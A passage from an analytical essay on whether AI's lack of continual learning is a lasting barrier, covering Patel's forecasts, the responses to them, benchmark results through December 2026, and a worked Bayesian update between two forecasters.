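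Questions that resolve in months also barely penalise a wrong growth rate, the error that did most damage to Cotra's 2020 forecast. Someone who assumes growth of 3.6 times a year when the true rate is 10.7 will be wrong by about 30% after three months, which is easy to miss in noisy data, and by a factor of almost 700 after six years. A good record on such questions shows that a forecaster reads news well, but it is weak evidence that they have the right growth rate. To test that, they need to record their assumed rate and compare it with new measurements every year.

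## A barrier still being tested: learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from experience without losing what they already know. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools with these models to rewrite transcripts, choose clips for social media and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these jobs and found no way to make them improve with practice, whereas his human editors had become very good by noticing small things and adjusting. He expected the lack of continual learning to hold back AI in white-collar work for years.

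Patel gave even odds to two predictions. The first was that by 2028, AI would do his small firm's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts and invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The second was that by 2032, AI would learn on the job in any white-collar role as easily and quickly as a person does. After six months, for example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

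The tax forecast is mostly about whether an agent can use a computer for a long time without going wrong. The agent could do the taxes and forget everything afterwards, so success in 2028 would be weak evidence about the 2032 forecast.

### Why models do not learn from their work

A language model stores its knowledge in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers freeze the weights when they release a model, so a user's corrections do not change them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, gives a technical reason for freezing them. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known about it for over 35 years.

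Models do learn within a session, from the text in their context window. When Patel rewrote a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions improved, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Context windows are also small compared with the amount of material a job involves. Several companies offered windows of 1 to 2 million tokens in early 2026, and an hour of video takes about a million, according to Patel's June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. If an editor watched 500 hours of footage in six months, that footage would fill at least 250 of the largest windows. Patel also calculates that Llama 3 70B, an older open model, needs 320 kilobytes of memory for each token in context, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens.

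Many agents write notes at the end of a session and read them at the start of the next. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student plays once, writes down what went wrong and leaves, and the next beginner has to play from what the last one wrote. He also saw Claude Code undo an improvement he had worked out with it, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the improvement.

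Retraining the weights on one user's work would avoid both problems, but a model needs far more examples than a person does. The coding tool Cursor keeps retraining its autocomplete model on over 400 million requests a day to improve at one task, suggesting edits that programmers accept. One firm would generate far less feedback. Developers can also train a small set of extra weights while leaving the originals unchanged. This takes little computing power and prevents forgetting, but it works better for small adjustments than for new skills.

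### The case that the barrier is weak

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Others think longer context windows could bypass the problem, and Patel's June 2026 essay sets out their argument fairly. Employees often need six months before they are worth their pay, so a window that held six months of work might be enough. Training would still be wasteful, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

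Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought Patel had given up on notes too early. If a few rewritten paragraphs improved the suggestions, Patel could save a set of those paragraphs and load it at the start of every session. Mowshowitz also thought the saxophone comparison was unfair to models. A model can read far longer notes than a student, write programs to do parts of the job, and start again from the same state as often as needed. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both of Patel's forecasts.

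Kokotajlo and Greenblatt replied in comments included in the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) version of the essay. Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expected automated programmers to speed up AI research first. Greenblatt argued that people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. AI is worse at judging its own work and needs more examples, but he saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He expected AI research to be fully automated before AI could match the best human learners.

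Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds that order implausible. He asks how an automated researcher could discover the method behind human learning while lacking a child's ability to learn. He also points out that AI companies pay experts to build practice exercises for particular skills, such as using Excel. He argues that these exercises would be a waste of money if models were about to learn such skills on the job. This second argument is weak, because a model that is better at Excel brings in revenue now, and a company can pay for the exercises while working on continual learning.

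### Evidence up to December 2026

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with strange hidden rules, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Each player had five or ten rounds to work out the rules. Between 21 and 30 students played each game, without AI or code. In the table, 100 is a reference score, usually the best possible, and the gain compares the last few rounds with the first few.

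| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory between rounds | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |

The agent learned more than the average student and came close to the best one. The comparison favours the students in the top row, because Li and colleagues picked the highest scorer in each game afterwards but averaged the agent's best rounds over three trials. The gap between the two Claude rows overstates what memory contributed, because the version without memory also ran in simpler software. In that software, four of the five methods of carrying experience forward still produced gains of between 9 and 12 points, so the agents were learning from earlier rounds.

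Some of the failures fit Patel's complaint about notes. After one failed attempt to combine two gems, one system wrote itself a rule against many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. Another model, Kimi K3, did better with the full record of earlier rounds than with any method that summarised it. Weaker models also struggled when the characters or menus changed but the rules stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of improvement fell by more than half, and Opus 5's by about a seventh. However, even the longest games lasted only ten rounds, while a job goes on for months.

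The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Over fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments for the same role. An agent had to pass one assignment to reach the next. In one task, the agent compares two versions of a processor design, measures a bug, adapts the fix, checks security and writes a notice for customers, reusing its earlier findings. The best of 17 systems, again Opus 5 in Claude Code, finished all five assignments in 23% of tasks when it could revise each assignment once after feedback.

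An agent that passed each assignment 75% of the time would finish five in a row about 24% of the time, so the result is better than it looks. It is also hard to interpret, because an agent may fail the fourth assignment either because it forgot something from the first or because the fourth is difficult. The exam's creators note that isolating the effect of learning would require a second run that resets the agent's memory before each assignment.

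Companies already use agents that learn in a limited way. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe an IBM system that extracts short lessons from an agent's past attempts and merges them into guidelines. Giving the model DeepSeek-V3.2 all 191 guidelines raised its completion rate on a standard test by 9.5 percentage points. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, tested stored skills on 382 workplace tasks. One round of refinement added 3.7 to 6.7 points, but some skills stopped helping when agents used them in a different role. *Learning on the Job* (2026) concludes that ordinary work gives agents enough feedback to learn with frozen weights. The gains measured so far are similar to what a good staff handbook might bring, and much smaller than what a person learns in six months.

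Changing a model's weights from experience is at an earlier stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which a model edited some of its own weights and raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. According to Inc. Russia, a startup called Trajectory sells a service that automatically retrains open models on feedback from a customer's own staff. Nvidia is among its customers, but that does not show how much the models learn.

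Patel's opinion of notes has not changed. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he wrote that no sequence of notes could make a beginner play the saxophone well on the first try. But one of the sponsor messages in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published that September, is for an agent his own team uses. It reads interview transcripts, suggests edits based on a file of his preferences and sends him its best clips. He had rated models 5 out of 10 at choosing clips, among other jobs. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and Patel still reviews the clips, but the agent is the kind of workaround Mowshowitz had recommended.

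In the September debate, Patel asked what technical reason might keep superintelligence from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might fail to generalise beyond their training while continual learning also remained unsolved, though he thought this unlikely. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, an OpenAI co-founder, expected progress to be limited wherever models had poor judgement or could not check their own work. Neither treated continual learning as the only obstacle.

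### Which predictions can be scored

None of the dated predictions is settled yet, but three come due at the end of December.

| Prediction | Due | State on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning is easier than it seems (Amodei) | No date | Cannot be scored |
| Solved "in a satisfying way" (Douglas) | End of 2026 | No pass mark; a miss if it means learning like an employee |
| AI does a person's tax return from their email and receipts (Douglas and Trenton Bricken) | End of 2026 | Open; likely to miss |
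| AI labs release something they call continual learning (Patel) | End of 2026 | Open; Trajectory's product counts only if a startup does |
| AI does a small firm's taxes, even odds (Patel) | 2028 | Open |
| Flexible learning, even odds (Kokotajlo) | End of 2028 | Open |
| Learning on the job like a person, even odds (Patel) | 2032 | Open |
| If AI progress stopped, under 25% of white-collar employment would go (Patel) | No date | Cannot be scored, because progress did not stop |

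The tax forecast for 2026 looks likely to be wrong because computer use has improved more slowly than coding. Patel's explanation is that developers can set a thousand copies of an agent to work on the same programming task, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but that takes a lot of work. AI has still become much better at short office tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of the test's tasks in 2024, and that the completion rate has since roughly doubled on a corrected version of the test.

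The eighteen months since June 2025 give little reason to favour Patel's forecast over Kokotajlo's. If the yearly chance of the barrier falling is constant and both dates mean the end of the year, that chance is 9% on Patel's forecast and 18% on Kokotajlo's. The barrier then had an 87% chance of lasting eighteen months on Patel's forecast and a 74% chance on Kokotajlo's. The likelihood ratio is 1.17, which would move someone who trusted them equally from 50% to 54% in Patel's favour. Kokotajlo expected most of the progress to come late in his forecast period, so even this small shift is probably too large.

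### The barrier as a test

Patel's 2032 forecast is about how well an AI worker does the job, however it learns. A worker that succeeded with notes alone would therefore pass, although Patel thinks that impossible. A forecaster could write the barrier claim like this:

| Part of the claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Fill the same office post in each of 20 small firms for six months, with the instructions and feedback that a new employee gets |
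| Pass mark | In at least 10 firms, work in the sixth month that is as good as that of a person hired at the same time, and better than that of an identical AI whose memory the testers wipe every week |
| Tries | One six-month run in each firm |
| Methods | Notes, long context, retraining or anything else, but no engineer may adapt the system to a firm; cost no higher than the person's pay |
| Date | AI fails until at least the end of 2032 |
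| Judge | Three managers from other firms, who do not know who did the work |
| Timeline | Chance that AI can do all AI research without people by the end of 2032: 60% if AI has passed by then; 0% or 25% if it has not, depending on the forecaster |

Including the AI with the wiped memory helps distinguish the effect of learning on the job from that of general ability. If that AI also matches the person, the job never required learning, and AI has bypassed the barrier for that job.

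The end milestone is the automation of AI research because Patel and Greenblatt disagree about whether it can come before human-like learning.

### A starting probability

The probabilities from here on are illustrative. The starting probability should reflect only what a forecaster could have known about the barrier in June 2025, so that later results are not counted twice.

The checks on this barrier gave mixed results. No theorem or physical law ruled out learning on the job, but learning from little data seemed to require a new idea. Patel's saxophone argument was about notes and did not rule out longer contexts or new ways of training. Academics had worked on catastrophic forgetting for decades, though mostly with small models, and Greenblatt thought companies had found easier improvements elsewhere. Substitutes existed but were limited. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that written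 memory gives a model information, but intelligence improves only with the next generation of models.

Past barriers give a rough base rate for how often such barriers fall. Six of the claims had a usable test and a clear result after five years or less. Four fell (grammar, combining details in images, publishable theorems and a Millennium problem) and two held (driving and the ImageNet error rate). Counting the two mathematical results as one development leaves three falls in five cases, and Laplace's formula then gives a 4/7, or 57%, chance of a fall. If people record falls twice as readily as holds, the chance drops to 40%.

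A starting belief of 50% that the barrier is a lasting limit fits this range. Using the earlier assumption that the yearly chance of the barrier falling is 5% if it is a lasting limit and 25% if it is a removable obstacle, the barrier has a 49% chance of falling within five years. The chance that AI passes by the end of 2032 is 60%, a little above Patel's even odds.

### Two updates from the same evidence

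Two forecasters start from these figures and agree that eighteen months have gone by without a pass. A lasting limit was 1.43 times as likely as a removable obstacle to hold that long, since (0.95/0.75)^1.5 ≈ 1.43.

The two forecasters disagree about the memory results. The cautious forecaster thinks agents would have learned short games and useful office routines whether or not learning a whole job needs a new idea. The generous forecaster thinks notes and context can grow into learning on the job, so results this good were unlikely if the limit was lasting. Both treat the games, the guidelines and the stored skills as one piece of evidence, because all three come from models getting better at using text about past attempts.

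| | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a lasting limit, June 2025 | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio for eighteen months without a pass | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Chance of the memory results if a lasting limit | 72% | 30% |
| Chance of the memory results if a removable obstacle | 90% | 90% |
| Ratio for the memory results | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Belief in a lasting limit, December 2026 | 53% | 32% |
| Chance that AI passes by the end of 2032 | 53% | 64% |
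| Chance of the milestone by then if AI still fails | 0% | 25% |
| Chance of the milestone by the end of 2032 | 32% | 47% |

Since June 2025, the cautious forecaster has become more pessimistic about the barrier and the generous one more optimistic. But their different readings of the evidence explain less of the gap between their timelines than their disagreement over whether AI research can be automated without human-like learning. If the cautious forecaster adopted the generous reading of the memory results and changed nothing else, the 32% would rise by about 7 points. If the cautious forecaster instead accepted a 25% chance of automating AI research without human-like learning, it would rise by about 12 points. Memory benchmarks can't settle whether such automation is possible. Better evidence would come from checking, inside AI companies, whether agents that forget between sessions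 can run a research project that lasts for months.

### What could move both forecasters by the end of 2027

Patel's June 2026 essay sketches how learning on the job might work by the end of 2027. A model works alongside a person for a week, and the person gives it a thumbs up. The developer then trains the original model, which lacks the week's context, to make the same predictions as the version that has it. This technique, called on-policy self-distillation, would move some of the week's lessons into the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. Patel attached no probability to his sketch, but a forecaster can turn it into a shorter version of the six-month test.

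In this version, an AI worker does a real job for three months alongside an identical worker whose memory the testers wipe every week. If only the first worker kept improving into the third month, the cautious forecaster could no longer object that the evidence comes from short games. If the first worker stopped improving after a few weeks, the generous forecaster would have to explain why notes had stopped helping.

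Suppose both forecasters give the improvement a 15% chance of appearing in the trial if the limit is lasting and a 60% chance if the obstacle is removable. The likelihood ratio for a lasting limit over a removable obstacle is then 0.15/0.60, or 1/4, if the improvement appears, and 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, if it doesn't.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Cautious belief in a lasting limit | Generous belief in a lasting limit |
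|---|---|---|
| Now | 53% | 32% |
| The worker keeps improving for three months | 22% | 11% |
| The trial takes place and improvement stops early | 71% | 50% |

If nobody runs the trial, neither row applies, and both forecasters should make only the small adjustment for another year without a pass.
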